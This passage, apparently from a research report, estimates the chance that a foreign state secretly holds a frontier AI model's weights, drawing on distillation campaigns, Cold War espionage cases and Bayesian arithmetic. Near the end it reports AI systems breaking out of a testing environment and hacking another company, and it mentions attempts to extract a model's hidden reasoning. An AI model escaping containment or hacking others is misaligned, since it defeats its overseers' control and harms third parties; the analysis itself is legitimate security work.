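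These campaigns provide an explanation other than weight theft for almost any rival model. A Chinese model that reasons like Claude, makes Claude's mistakes or even calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from copied answers. Some Moonshot customers who thought they were using Kimi were actually using Claude. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

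How much ability the copiers gain is disputed. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that adding another model's answers to a training programme is a hard research problem and doesn't always help. The quantities are large enough to matter. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The worked examples that DeepSeek used to train R1 came to an estimated 6.4 billion. But measuring the benefit would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the copied answers. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the companies has the data to do it.

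If distillation transfers less capability than the agencies believe, something else must explain more of the rivals' progress. Their own research is the most likely explanation, but weight theft also becomes slightly more plausible.

Anthropic's success at catching distillers could also make a developer too confident about catching thieves. A distiller has to send every question to the developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model, which keeps records. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Somebody who runs stolen weights on their own computers sends the developer nothing, so the detected campaigns are little evidence about *s*.

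### Does heavy distillation mean the weights are safe?

A company that already had Claude's weights would seem to have little reason to ask Claude 151 million questions through fake accounts. It could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, without paying for accounts or losing them to bans.

Attempts to extract hidden reasoning strengthen this argument. American developers usually conceal or summarise the step-by-step reasoning their models produce before answering, partly to make distillation harder. Anthropic reports that one laboratory tested more than 12,000 ways of getting Claude to reveal it. Anyone running the weights on their own machines could read the reasoning directly, so the campaigns are good evidence that the companies behind them did not then have the weights of the models they were copying.

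The proposition, however, is about states, and an intelligence service that had stolen a model might not share it with Alibaba or DeepSeek, because any engineer who learned of the theft could reveal it. Giving the weights to several competing companies would be even riskier. If the service kept the model to itself, the companies would behave the same way whether or not their government had a copy.

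Even a company that had the weights might continue distilling. Chinese developers are short of chips, and CNAS points out that distillation uses American computers to produce the training data, which frees the developers' own computers for other work. Continuing to distil would also help hide gains from a theft, though there is no evidence that anyone has done this.

States combine different ways of catching up. CNAS lists industrial espionage, distillation and the effort to obtain more chips as things China is doing at once. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts an American official's statement that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips, while the company was also distilling American models. A laboratory that does both is unlikely to see either as a reason to turn down stolen weights.

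How strongly heavy distillation counts as evidence against theft depends mainly on whether a state that stole the weights would share them with its companies. Suppose heavy distillation has a 90% chance of happening if no state has the weights. If a state that stole them would almost always share them, and its companies would then mostly stop distilling, the chance of seeing heavy distillation after a theft might be only 10%. Seeing it would then lower the worked example's estimate from 16% to 2%. If the state would usually keep the weights to itself, the chance might be 70%, and the estimate would fall only to 13%. An intelligence service seems more likely to keep the weights secret than to share them, so the smaller reduction is easier to defend.

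Distillation is even weaker evidence about whether a developer's unreleased models have been stolen. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are closed to the general public, but that can't show a lack of interest, since the usual fake accounts wouldn't give a distiller access. A state that wanted such a model's abilities would have fewer alternatives to stealing the weights. Even if it heavily distilled the developer's public models, that would be no reason to think it hadn't stolen the closed one.

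## Governments that misjudged whether their secrets had been taken

Historians have used rival states' archives to check whether governments were right about the safety of several older secrets. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI developer's belief about whether its weights have been stolen, but the governments' mistakes bear on how far to trust that belief. In three of the cases below, a government thought its secrets were safer than they were. In the fourth, the CIA spent years hunting for Soviet agents in its own ranks, but most of the agents it was looking for did not exist.

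Four famous cases can't supply a base rate, and they leave out any theft that is still secret. They also date from before organisations kept their secrets on computer networks. They are more useful for seeing how intelligent people with access to classified information misjudged whether secrets had been stolen.

### Soviet atomic espionage

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates, after the Second World War, of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. In October 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested a bomb. The United States found out from radioactive contamination over the North Pacific, which the CIA's director reported to President Truman on 9 September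 (Burr, 2019).

The forecast depended mainly on how much uranium the Soviets were thought to have. Prewar geological surveys suggested that they had little good ore, and the Americans and British had bought up most of the known supply elsewhere. But in January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Thirty tons of calcium was enough to extract up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The CIA's analysts saw that this implied a large bomb programme, but dismissed the idea because they estimated that the Soviets had too little ore for one.

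American officials knew that Soviet spies had infiltrated the wartime bomb project. A Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Canada in 1945 had exposed Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who gave the Soviets uranium samples. But the CIA's analysts thought the Soviets had gained nothing from spying. Steury found that they still held this view in July 1950, almost six months after Klaus Fuchs, a far more important spy, confessed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, knew more than anyone about the spies in it. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves seems to have ignored them when he forecast how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. His forecasts ran as long as 20 years.

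Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from August 1944 to June 1946. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he gave the Soviets written data on the bomb and on the main American process for enriching uranium, among other information. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of the moulds for the explosives that squeeze the bomb's core. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, also spied. Groves's security officers tapped telephones and read letters, but they caught none of the spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015).

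Soviet telegrams exposed Fuchs because Moscow had reused some code keys that were safe only if used once. The mistake let American codebreakers read parts of its wartime messages years later, in a project called Venona. A memo by AFSA (1950), the US armed forces' codebreaking agency, records that the FBI and British intelligence identified the spy code-named REST as Fuchs in August 1949. That was five years after he arrived at Los Alamos, and the same month as the first Soviet atomic test.

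Even after Venona, the US government underestimated the theft. The memo also stated that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the spy ring, but the FBI never arrested Hall. Historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

Historians still dispute how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. The Joint Committee put it at 18 months or more. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated one to two years for Fuchs alone, according to a 1950 news report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Neither had direct knowledge of the Soviet programme. David Holloway, a historian who later interviewed some of its scientists, argues in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviets could have built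 a bomb without the stolen information, though more slowly. He also stresses that they were badly short of uranium. If the uranium supply limited their progress, a stolen design would have saved them less time than the Americans took to develop it. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can quantify the saving, because the Soviets redid the work themselves.

Even two years would explain only about half of the CIA's error of nearly four years. Steury attributes the rest to things the analysts missed or undervalued, including Soviet uranium deposits, the help of German scientists, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. The early test was therefore only weak evidence of espionage, even though large-scale espionage had taken place.

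### Enigma

The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages on a machine called Enigma. Polish mathematicians learned to read some of the messages before the war, and in 1939 they shared their methods with Britain. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes numerous German investigations, all of which certified the ciphers as secure. The Germans kept using Enigma until the war ended in 1945, and the British government admitted only in 1974 that it had read their messages on a massive scale.

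The Germans had plenty of evidence that Poland had been reading their messages. Meyer reports in *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), that in 1939 the Germans captured Polish documents containing decrypted German messages. They also questioned Polish prisoners, but the ones who talked didn't know how the messages had been decrypted. An officer in the German army's codebreaking service disliked his counterpart at the high command and never let him see the documents.

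German experts found a weakness in how operators told each other which settings to use. They doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because that would have taken a special machine or a very long punch-card operation. The Poles had built such a machine. The Germans changed the procedure, added some wiring connections and did not investigate further.

The German navy grew suspicious again in 1943. It checked where its submarines had met at sea that August and found that, for most of the month, Allied forces had visited every meeting point. A German agent in Washington reported that the Allies were reading the submarines' orders. The navy left open whether this was true and preferred to blame radar and traitors.

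Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, explains why the Germans found such explanations attractive. The Allies had radar, reconnaissance aircraft and spies, any of which could have led them to a submarine. The British also gave every operation based on a decrypted message a plausible cover story, often by sending an aircraft to "discover" a submarine whose position they already knew. Replacing Enigma would have meant getting new equipment to every unit in the middle of a war, while a suspected traitor required only tighter security.

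The naval service that investigated complaints from the submarine commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, also had a conflict of interest, because it was responsible for the navy's ciphers. An earlier version of Smith's article, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, quotes Dönitz as recalling that the ciphers were "checked and rechecked".

Repeated inquiries, like repeated searches of the same logs, provide much less evidence when they share a mistake. Suppose a German official had started from a 30% chance that the Allies had broken Enigma, and each inquiry had a 50% chance of detecting a break. Three independent inquiries that found nothing should have lowered the estimate to 5%. But if the investigators all assumed that no enemy would build machinery on the necessary scale, three inquiries were little better evidence than one, and the estimate should have fallen only to about 18%.

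Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans were acting as if they knew that the Allies could read Enigma, contrary to the common view that they never suspected anything. They thought a traitor or a captured list of settings was responsible. They forbade users to send secret information over Enigma and moved sensitive messages to another cipher, which they trusted completely but which the Allies were also reading. A new part that might have defeated the codebreakers had been ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure.

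### The Walker ring

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 with a sample of the secret settings for a cipher machine, according to FBI Studies (2015). He retired from the Navy in 1976 but kept selling material from Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was still serving. Walker also recruited his brother and son. The FBI arrested him in May 1985.

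During those years the Navy believed its messages were secure. It knew that North Korea had captured its most widely used cipher machine in 1968, along with the spy ship *Pueblo*. But a good cipher should protect messages even if the enemy has the machine, as long as its settings, called keys, stay secret. Smith thinks most of the Navy's systems probably were safe from codebreakers, but this didn't protect the messages because Walker was selling the keys.

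There were signs of a leak. Soviet ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises, and Soviet forces reacted with surprising calm to American operations near their coasts. When the Navy investigated, it usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. From the early 1970s on, Rich Haver, one of its most experienced analysts of the Soviet fleet, sometimes wondered whether the ciphers had been compromised, but he had no proof.

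Smith suggests that the Americans had many of the same reasons as the Germans for trusting their ciphers. The NSA, which was responsible for protecting the messages, may have been reluctant to conclude that its own systems had failed. Replacing them worldwide would have been extremely expensive, and hard to justify without firm evidence of a breach. It might not have worked either, since Whitworth could have passed on the new keys.

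Walker's former wife, Barbara, exposed him by calling the FBI in Boston in November 1984. She had known about the spying almost from the beginning, according to *Decade of the Spy*, a history of American counterintelligence. The Virginian-Pilot (2020) reports that the FBI did not take her seriously at first. She later said she would never have told anyone if she had known her son was involved. The Navy's own checks had failed to catch Walker, who forged the forms when his security clearance came up for renewal.

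A month after the arrests, the head of the Navy said the Navy had the problem "bounded". Later that summer a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages, which is about 160 a day over 17 years.

### Angleton's search for Soviet agents

From 1954 to 1974, James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff, which protects the agency from foreign spies. He became convinced that the KGB had agents high up in the CIA. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, Robarge (2009) considers this suspicion reasonable at first. Several Western intelligence services discovered Soviet agents in their ranks around 1960. One was Kim Philby, a British officer who had been a close contact of Angleton's in Washington.

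Angleton relied heavily on Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) describes how Golitsyn's accusations grew. He first reported a single Soviet agent in the CIA, known as Sasha, and ruled out any agent as senior as the head of a country desk. In October 1964 he named five CIA employees as Soviet agents and said that there could be 30. One of the five, Igor Orlov, was a real Soviet agent. He was Sasha, a CIA contract agent who had stopped working for the agency in 1961. Golitsyn based the other accusations on CIA files that Angleton had helped him see and on his own theories about how the KGB worked.

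Angleton's theory allowed no evidence to count against it. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, Angleton and Golitsyn decided that Moscow had sent him to protect its agents in the CIA. On this theory, any Soviet source who supported Nosenko had to be a fake too. But if Nosenko was telling the truth, a genuine source would also have supported him, so such support could not count in favour of the theory.

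The search did a lot of harm. The CIA held Nosenko for more than three years, about two of them in near-total isolation. In 1963 it pressured the officer Peter Karlow into resigning, although the FBI had concluded that he was not Sasha. The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016) reports that the agency apologised more than 25 years later and paid him nearly $500,000. Investigators went through the files of scores of officers, and other careers stalled.

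CIA veterans told Royden's sources that the suspicion had also paralysed operations against the Soviet Union, the agency's most important target, because Angleton treated nearly every Soviet volunteer as a plant. He distrusted, for example, Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who became one of the CIA's most productive sources. The Soviets arrested Polyakov around 1985 and later executed him, after two real Soviet agents, Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, confirmed that he was a spy.

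The FBI left the joint search after three months, and in 1968 the CIA's Office of Security concluded that Nosenko was genuine. Angleton never accepted this, and he kept his job until the agency's director forced him out in December 1974. He still has defenders, including Tennent Bagley, one of Nosenko's handlers. Robarge writes that no Soviet agent apart from Sasha is known to have worked inside the CIA while Angleton ran counterintelligence. Another could still be undiscovered, as Seborer was for 70 years, but that would not justify Angleton's accusations.

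Even if Angleton was right that the CIA probably had a Soviet agent, he could still have had almost no reason to suspect any particular officer. If one of an agency's 10,000 employees is a spy, a randomly chosen employee has a 0.01% chance of being that spy. Evidence that made an officer 100 times as likely to be guilty would raise that chance only to about 1%.

### Why the estimates went wrong

In three of the cases, the people assessing the danger had a stake in the answer. The German naval service and the NSA were judging systems they were responsible for, and Angleton had built his career around Soviet deception. The CIA's atomic analysts fit this pattern less well because they had no system to defend, but many had worked on the American bomb and assumed that the Soviets would need about as long for each step. Reassurance from the people who protect a secret deserves less weight, as does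 an alarm from someone who has already decided that there is a spy.

The thieves also hid how they used the material. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work on the Soviet bomb, couldn't tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he presented stolen ideas as his own in meetings and seminars, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The KGB kept the Walker case so secret that Yurchenko learned about it only when he had to investigate how the FBI had caught Walker.

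They couldn't hide every effect, but each sign had an innocent explanation, and the victims tended to consider the signs one at a time. Suppose an official starts with a 5% probability of a theft and then sees five odd events, each twice as likely if a theft has occurred. Any one event raises the probability only to about 10%, but all five raise it to 63% if they are independent. For this reason, Smith recommended a permanent committee of intelligence agencies to collect such oddities. However, radar could have explained many of the submarine losses at once, in which case the losses were not independent signs. Angleton made the opposite mistake when he treated many accusations as independent even though they all came from Golitsyn.

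Most of the discoveries came from outside the victim's monitoring. Decrypted Soviet messages exposed Fuchs, an angry former wife exposed Walker, and a defector supplied the lead to Sasha. The selection of cases exaggerates this pattern, because a theft that the victim's guards catch in the first week rarely becomes a famous misjudgement. But the outside discoveries also depended heavily on luck. If Moscow had never reused its keys, or if Barbara Walker had known that her son was involved, both thefts could have stayed hidden for much longer, even with no better security.

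## Combining the inputs into an estimate

The worked example used two invented inputs, a 20% prior and a 75% share of thefts that go undetected, to get a 16% chance that a foreign state secretly holds the imaginary developer's best model. We can choose inputs more carefully using RAND's security levels and how long known spies went undetected, but these still involve guesswork. The table shows three cases for a year-old model.

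| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious state operations a year (*n*) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that each one succeeds (*q*) | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| Prior (*p*) | 10% | 28% | 58% |
| Median time to discovery | 122 days | 122 days | 400 days |
| Share of thefts never discovered (*u*) | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Undetected share (*s*) | 42% | 57% | 87% |
| Posterior | 4% | 18% | 54% |

The prior comes from the formula for repeated attacks, *s* from the discovery curve, and the posterior from Bayes' rule. The posteriors use unrounded inputs, so putting the rounded values of 58% and 87% into Bayes' rule gives 55% instead of 54%.

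The low case is optimistic about both theft and detection. It assumes that a state operation has only a 5% chance of succeeding against a developer at about SL3, and that every theft eventually comes to light. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI development scenario AI 2027, quantifies RAND's security levels. Under its definition, a developer reaches SL4 for weights only if it has a 95% chance of stopping a standard state operation that tries to steal them in under two months. The 5% assumption therefore implies security about one level above the developer's rating.

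The high case assumes that a standard state operation gets through each of SL3's two layers of defence 60% of the time, and that half of all thefts never become public. It also uses the 400-day BRICKSTORM average as a median, which overstates the median, but correcting this lowers the result only to 53%.

The low and high cases each combine several extreme values. These combinations are more likely than they would be if the inputs were independent. A developer with poor security is both easier to steal from and slower to notice a theft, so high values of *q* and *s* tend to go together.

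A planner who needs a single number should consider a weighted average rather than automatically taking the middle estimate. If the middle case gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the average is 24%. This is above the middle estimate because the high case is much further from it than the low case.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case, with its posterior of 18%, and changes one input at a time.

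| Input | Range tried | Resulting posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one operation succeeds | 5% to 35% | 6% to 44% |
| Serious operations a year | 1 to 5 | 9% to 42% |
| Median time to discovery | 60 to 400 days | 14% to 24% |
| Share of thefts never discovered | 0% to 50% | 14% to 21% |

The first two inputs, which determine the prior, matter far more than the two that determine *s*. Finding no theft can't raise the probability that a theft occurred, so with a 28% prior the posterior can't exceed 28%, however bad the developer is at detection.

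Detection still matters. The table covers only values of *s* that seem plausible for a laboratory today. If a developer could show that it would have noticed 95% of thefts, its posterior would be about 2% in the middle case. Greatly improving detection would therefore change the estimate a lot, even though learning more about today's detection would change it only a little.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

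The most useful evidence would be about *q*, the chance that one operation succeeds. A developer could hire red teams to imitate state operations. If it starts by treating 5%, 15% and 35% as equally likely values of *q*, the average prior probability of theft is 32%. If three full-scale imitations all fail, the low values of *q* become more likely and the prior drops to 24%. If one of the three reaches the weights, the prior rises to 40%.

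Real red teams can't bribe employees or threaten their families, and few have $10 million and a year to spend, so a red team's failure to steal the model is weaker evidence than this arithmetic implies. Success is stronger evidence, because a state could probably do at least as well.

To test detection, the developer could have a trusted team copy out a dummy file the size of the weights without warning the security staff. If the staff notice eight of ten attempts, detection works reasonably well for the storage tested. The test doesn't cover copies of the weights that the developer has forgotten. Longer logs and old backups would also help investigators.

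The number of operations is much harder for a developer to learn, because the developer sees only the attempts it catches. The best evidence would be a foreign state's list of targets, which only another state is likely to obtain.

### Models that last only months

The three cases assume a year-old model, but leading developers often replace their flagships sooner than that. A newer model has had less time to be a target, although the developer has also had less time to discover a theft. With the middle case's other inputs, the posterior grows with the model's age:

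| Age of the model | Prior | Undetected share | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 84% | 7% |
| 6 months | 15% | 72% | 11% |
| 12 months | 28% | 57% | 18% |
| 24 months | 48% | 43% | 28% |

In these figures, each month without a detected theft raises the probability that the model has already been stolen, because the chance of a new theft grows faster than the chance of having discovered an old one.

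The table also assumes that each theft takes one model and that the thief then leaves the developer's network. The proposition concerns only the most capable model, so a stolen copy stops counting once the developer releases a better one. How useful the old copy remains depends on the thief's purpose. A spy service that wants help with surveillance could use last year's model for a long time, while a state trying to catch up in AI research would want the newest.

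A thief who stays in the network can take each new model as it appears. Suppose a developer released its current flagship six months ago and the previous one six months before that. If every thief leaves after one theft, the prior for the current model is 15%. If every thief keeps their access, it is 28%, the same as for a single model exposed for the whole year. If half keep their access, it is about 21%. It is therefore worth searching for intruders before a release and moving the new weights to machines that the old network can't reach.

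### Several developers and several thieves

A government worries about theft from any of its country's leading developers. Each developer does too, because a rival state that has stolen a competitor's model may not need to steal another. If three developers each have an 18% chance of an undetected theft and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%. If the three are so closely linked that a theft from one always means a theft from all, the chance is still 18%.

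The truth is presumably in between, because the developers use some of the same cloud companies, contractors and software, and the same few spy services target them. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared weakness and half from its own, the chance of at least one theft is about 33%.

These links also make one developer's discoveries relevant to the others. If half of each developer's risk is shared, a confirmed theft at one should raise the estimate for each of the others from 18% to about 57% until somebody works out how the thief got in. The estimate should then rise further if the thief came in through a shared supplier, or fall most of the way back to 18% if a disgruntled employee at the first developer acted alone.

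The number of possible thieves also depends on the purpose of the estimate. According to the background to a question about Russia on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, the country can't make its own AI chips and relies on smuggling or Chinese exports. In the worst case described there, Russia steals a frontier model and uses its few chips to run as many copies as possible, which would be enough for hacking or surveillance.

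If one of the two operations in the middle case is Chinese and the other Russian, each state has a 15% prior and a posterior of about 9%. China's 9% may be the relevant figure for a plan concerned only with a state that could use the model to speed up its own AI research on a large scale, while the combined 18% is the relevant figure for a plan concerned with cyberattacks. The two states can't be treated separately if one would trade a copy to the other, and Russia, which is short of chips, would have a reason to offer one.

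### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No dataset gives the chance that a state operation against an AI laboratory succeeds, so a developer has to ask people who know about such operations to estimate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can be done. The project, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state's best hackers.

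Each model splits the attack into steps, chosen from a standard list of 14 that includes getting in, gaining more permissions and moving data out. Multiplying the steps' chances together gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. For stealing weights, an expert might estimate a 70% chance of getting in, 70% of gaining the necessary permissions, 50% of reaching the weights and 60% of copying them out. The product is about 15%, which is the value of *q* in the middle case.

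The product is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Attackers who have already reached the weights are probably much more skilled than average. An expert who pictures an average attacker might give 30% for the last step instead of 60%, which would halve the answer to 7%. Murray and colleagues therefore asked their experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded.

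The number of steps can also distort the estimate. Four steps at 70% each give 24%, while seven give 8%. Splitting the same attack into smaller steps should raise the probability of each one, but people rarely give a step 95% even when that is accurate. A long chain also tends to leave out alternative paths. An intruder who can't get an administrator's password may find a badly protected backup and skip two steps. Murray and colleagues simplified their models by leaving out such paths and treating every step as either a complete success or a complete failure. For steps that an attacker repeats, they asked for one probability covering all the repetitions, which they acknowledge is hard to estimate.

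Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. This lets people correct misunderstandings without having to agree. One expert, for example, had given a value a third of the baseline they were supposed to start from, apparently without noticing.

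The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. The difference still suggests that a panel would find it harder to agree on the number of operations, *n*, than on the probability *q*.

A developer also shouldn't give more weight to the experts who sound most certain. Experts who took disagreement seriously would have given wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average. Some did, but others hardly widened theirs. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range ranged from 0.08 to 0.8.

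Combining experts' answers in a different order can change the estimate substantially. Suppose one expert thinks each of an attack's four steps has a 90% chance of working, and another thinks 30%. Averaging their figures step by step gives 60% for each step and 13% for the whole attack. Multiplying each expert's figures first gives 66% and 0.8%, which average to 33%. The second method is better because an expert who thinks laboratories are weak at one step usually thinks they are weak at the others too. Murray and colleagues used this method, drawing all the figures for each simulated attack from a single expert and giving every expert equal weight.

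Even the 33% is a strange summary, because neither expert believes it. The geometric mean of their odds, another common way to pool opinions, gives 11%. A panel should therefore report each expert's answer along with any average.

The project's numbers are unsuitable for direct use in an estimate of weight theft. The nine experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For the other eight, including the state espionage model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. Its answers implied that the AI of 2025 made state espionage less dangerous, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to Claude narrowing the ranges it was given. They also warn that public data cover only detected attacks, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

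### What a laboratory and a government can each see

Neither an AI developer nor an intelligence agency can make a good estimate alone. The developer knows how many copies of its weights exist, who can access them, how long it keeps its logs and what its investigators have found, but it knows little about who is trying to steal the weights. The agency may know which companies a foreign state has targeted and what happened to other victims, but it usually can't inspect a private company's network.

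| Input | Who should supply it | Evidence | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of serious operations | Intelligence agencies | Foreign target lists, attempts on other developers | Every three months |
| Chance that one succeeds | Outside testers with access to the developer's systems | Imitation attacks, reviews of who can reach the weights | Every six months, and after major changes |
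| Time to discovery | Agencies and incident-response companies | Intrusions that victims have found | Every year |
| Share of thefts never discovered | Intelligence agencies | Intrusions known only from spying on the thieves | Every year |
| Signs of a theft | The developer | Logs, decoys, staff investigations | As they appear |

An intelligence agency could measure much more accurately than anyone else what share of intrusions victims miss, because by spying on hackers it can learn of thefts that a consultant such as Mandiant would never hear about. Suppose it learns of ten intrusions at technology companies this way, and the companies found six of them on their own. That suggests victims miss about 40%. The true share is likely higher, since hackers careless enough to be spied on are probably also easier for their victims to catch.

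Agencies may refuse to share what they know to protect their sources, but they could still send the developer one number, the factor by which their evidence multiplies the odds of a theft. An informant's report that is four times as likely after a theft as without one gives a factor of four, which raises the middle case's estimate from 18% to 47%. If the agency has found nothing, and would have learned of 30% of the thefts that the developer missed, the factor is 0.7 and the estimate falls to 13%. If agencies sent a factor every three months, even when nothing had changed, the arrival of a message would not reveal that they had a new source.

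If the developer's value of *s* already includes the chance that an agency would have warned it, multiplying by 0.7 as well counts the absence of a warning twice and makes the estimate too low. The two sides should therefore exchange inputs and factors, and only one of them should do the final calculation. Whoever does it should be outside the security team, because the German naval service and the NSA badly misjudged the ciphers they were responsible for.

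The government also needs information from the developer, and the law may not ensure that it gets it. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that existing American state laws cover every serious security incident at an AI company. The laws it discusses require reports only when several disputed conditions hold at once. A company often can't tell whether they hold without an investigation, which the report is supposed to start. Faisal quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, on the laboratories' security more generally, and she thinks they should be required to do more.

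Revising the whole estimate every three months seems reasonable, because in the middle case time alone adds about seven percentage points in a model's first three months and three to five in each of the next three quarters. Some events call for an immediate revision, including a new flagship model, the discovery of an intruder, a theft at another developer, and the publication of a tool that detects a back door nobody could previously find.

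### Published opinions and forecasts

The boldest public claim comes from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises US agencies on AI, who told The Washington Times (2024) in June 2024 that what American laboratories develop is "just being stolen on a routine basis". He and his brother Jeremie had interviewed insiders at leading laboratories for an investigation coordinated with the State Department, so he had more information than most commentators. But he spoke of "stuff", which could mean research ideas or code, and gave no example of stolen weights. The State Department replied that Gladstone's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views.

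According to the Harris brothers' source in the same article, a laboratory's security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had appeared that resembled the laboratory's work. This reassurance was misplaced, because the absence of such a model could be strong evidence against theft only if a state that stole a model would make it public.

Dean published a more specific forecast in April 2025, a scenario in which China steals the best American model in early 2027 and the US government finds out within a month. Detection that fast is optimistic compared with known espionage cases. If victims learned of every theft within a month, *s* would be at most about 8% for a year-old model, and the middle case's posterior would be 3%. Dean also polled security professionals at AI security workshops and reported a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American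 model before 2030, but people who attend these workshops are likely to be more worried than others in their profession.

In his scenario, Dean assumes that about five of the roughly 1,000 employees with broad access to a leading company's research secrets are leaking them to the other side. Dean bases this rate, about 0.5%, loosely on the wartime atomic bomb project. Leaking research ideas is much easier than moving terabytes of weights, but an employee who leaks ideas might also be willing to help steal weights.

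Forecasting websites have several questions on the subject, but none covers undetected theft. The most active one found, on Manifold, is whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack led to the theft of its model weights. In May 2026 the market probability was 41%, with 36 traders. Two automated traders betting against it put the chance at 18% and about 25%. One pointed out that a thief had to succeed and take weights in particular, and the company had to admit it.

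The worked example can be compared with that market. In the middle case, a developer has a 28% chance of a theft in a year and discovers 43% of the year's thefts by the end of it. If developers announce two of every five thefts they discover, as in the earlier table of 100 developers, each has about a 5% chance of announcing a theft in a given year. The chance that at least one of four independent developers does so is 18%. The market's estimate was 41%, more than twice as high, with only seven months left. Either the traders expected more theft or more disclosure than the middle case assumes, or the 36 people betting play money produced a poor estimate. None of the four companies appears to have announced such a theft by early December.

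In December 2025, a Manifold prediction market gave a 50% chance that before 2030 a government or another credible source would publicly blame a Russian group for stealing a frontier model's weights. Only three people had traded, so the 50% might be little more than the starting price. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about any theft or leak from a frontier laboratory before 2030 had six forecasters by December 2024, also too few to be useful.

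Another Metaculus question has little bearing on whether a state has stolen a model, because it concerns AI systems acting on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The question is whether anyone will confirm before 2027 that these systems took OpenAI model weights with them. In September 2026 the forecast was 7%, from 14 forecasters.

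*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covers the American agencies' joint warning of September 2026. That warning is about distillation and doesn't give a probability that a state already has any developer's weights either.

### Are the numbers just invented?

Many of the inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured the two that matter most, the number of operations and their chance of success. A figure such as 18% can also look more precise than it is, especially when someone quotes it without the range of 4% to 54%.

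But a safety plan that relies on a lead over foreign rivals already assumes some probability of theft. A plan that doesn't mention theft assumes zero, which is harder to defend than any of the three cases. Describing the risk as "low" or "serious" still leaves the probability unclear, because two people can agree on the word while one means 5% and the other 40%.

Rough numbers can also show what a confident claim implies. Suppose a security chief insists that the chance of an undetected theft is below 1%. Even with the low case's *s* of 42%, the prior would have to be under about 2.3%. With two operations a year, a laboratory at SL3 would have to defeat nearly 99 of every 100 state operations, and RAND doesn't promise anything close to that even for SL5.

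Two people who disagree can use the same method to find out why. If one believes the low case and the other the high case, their estimates are 50 percentage points apart. Giving the low case the high case's value of *q* raises its posterior from 4% to 37%, so most of their disagreement is about how often a state operation succeeds. They can therefore commission a red team instead of arguing about dwell times. Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain estimates because doing so lets experts identify exactly where they disagree.

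### Can anyone check a forecast that never resolves?

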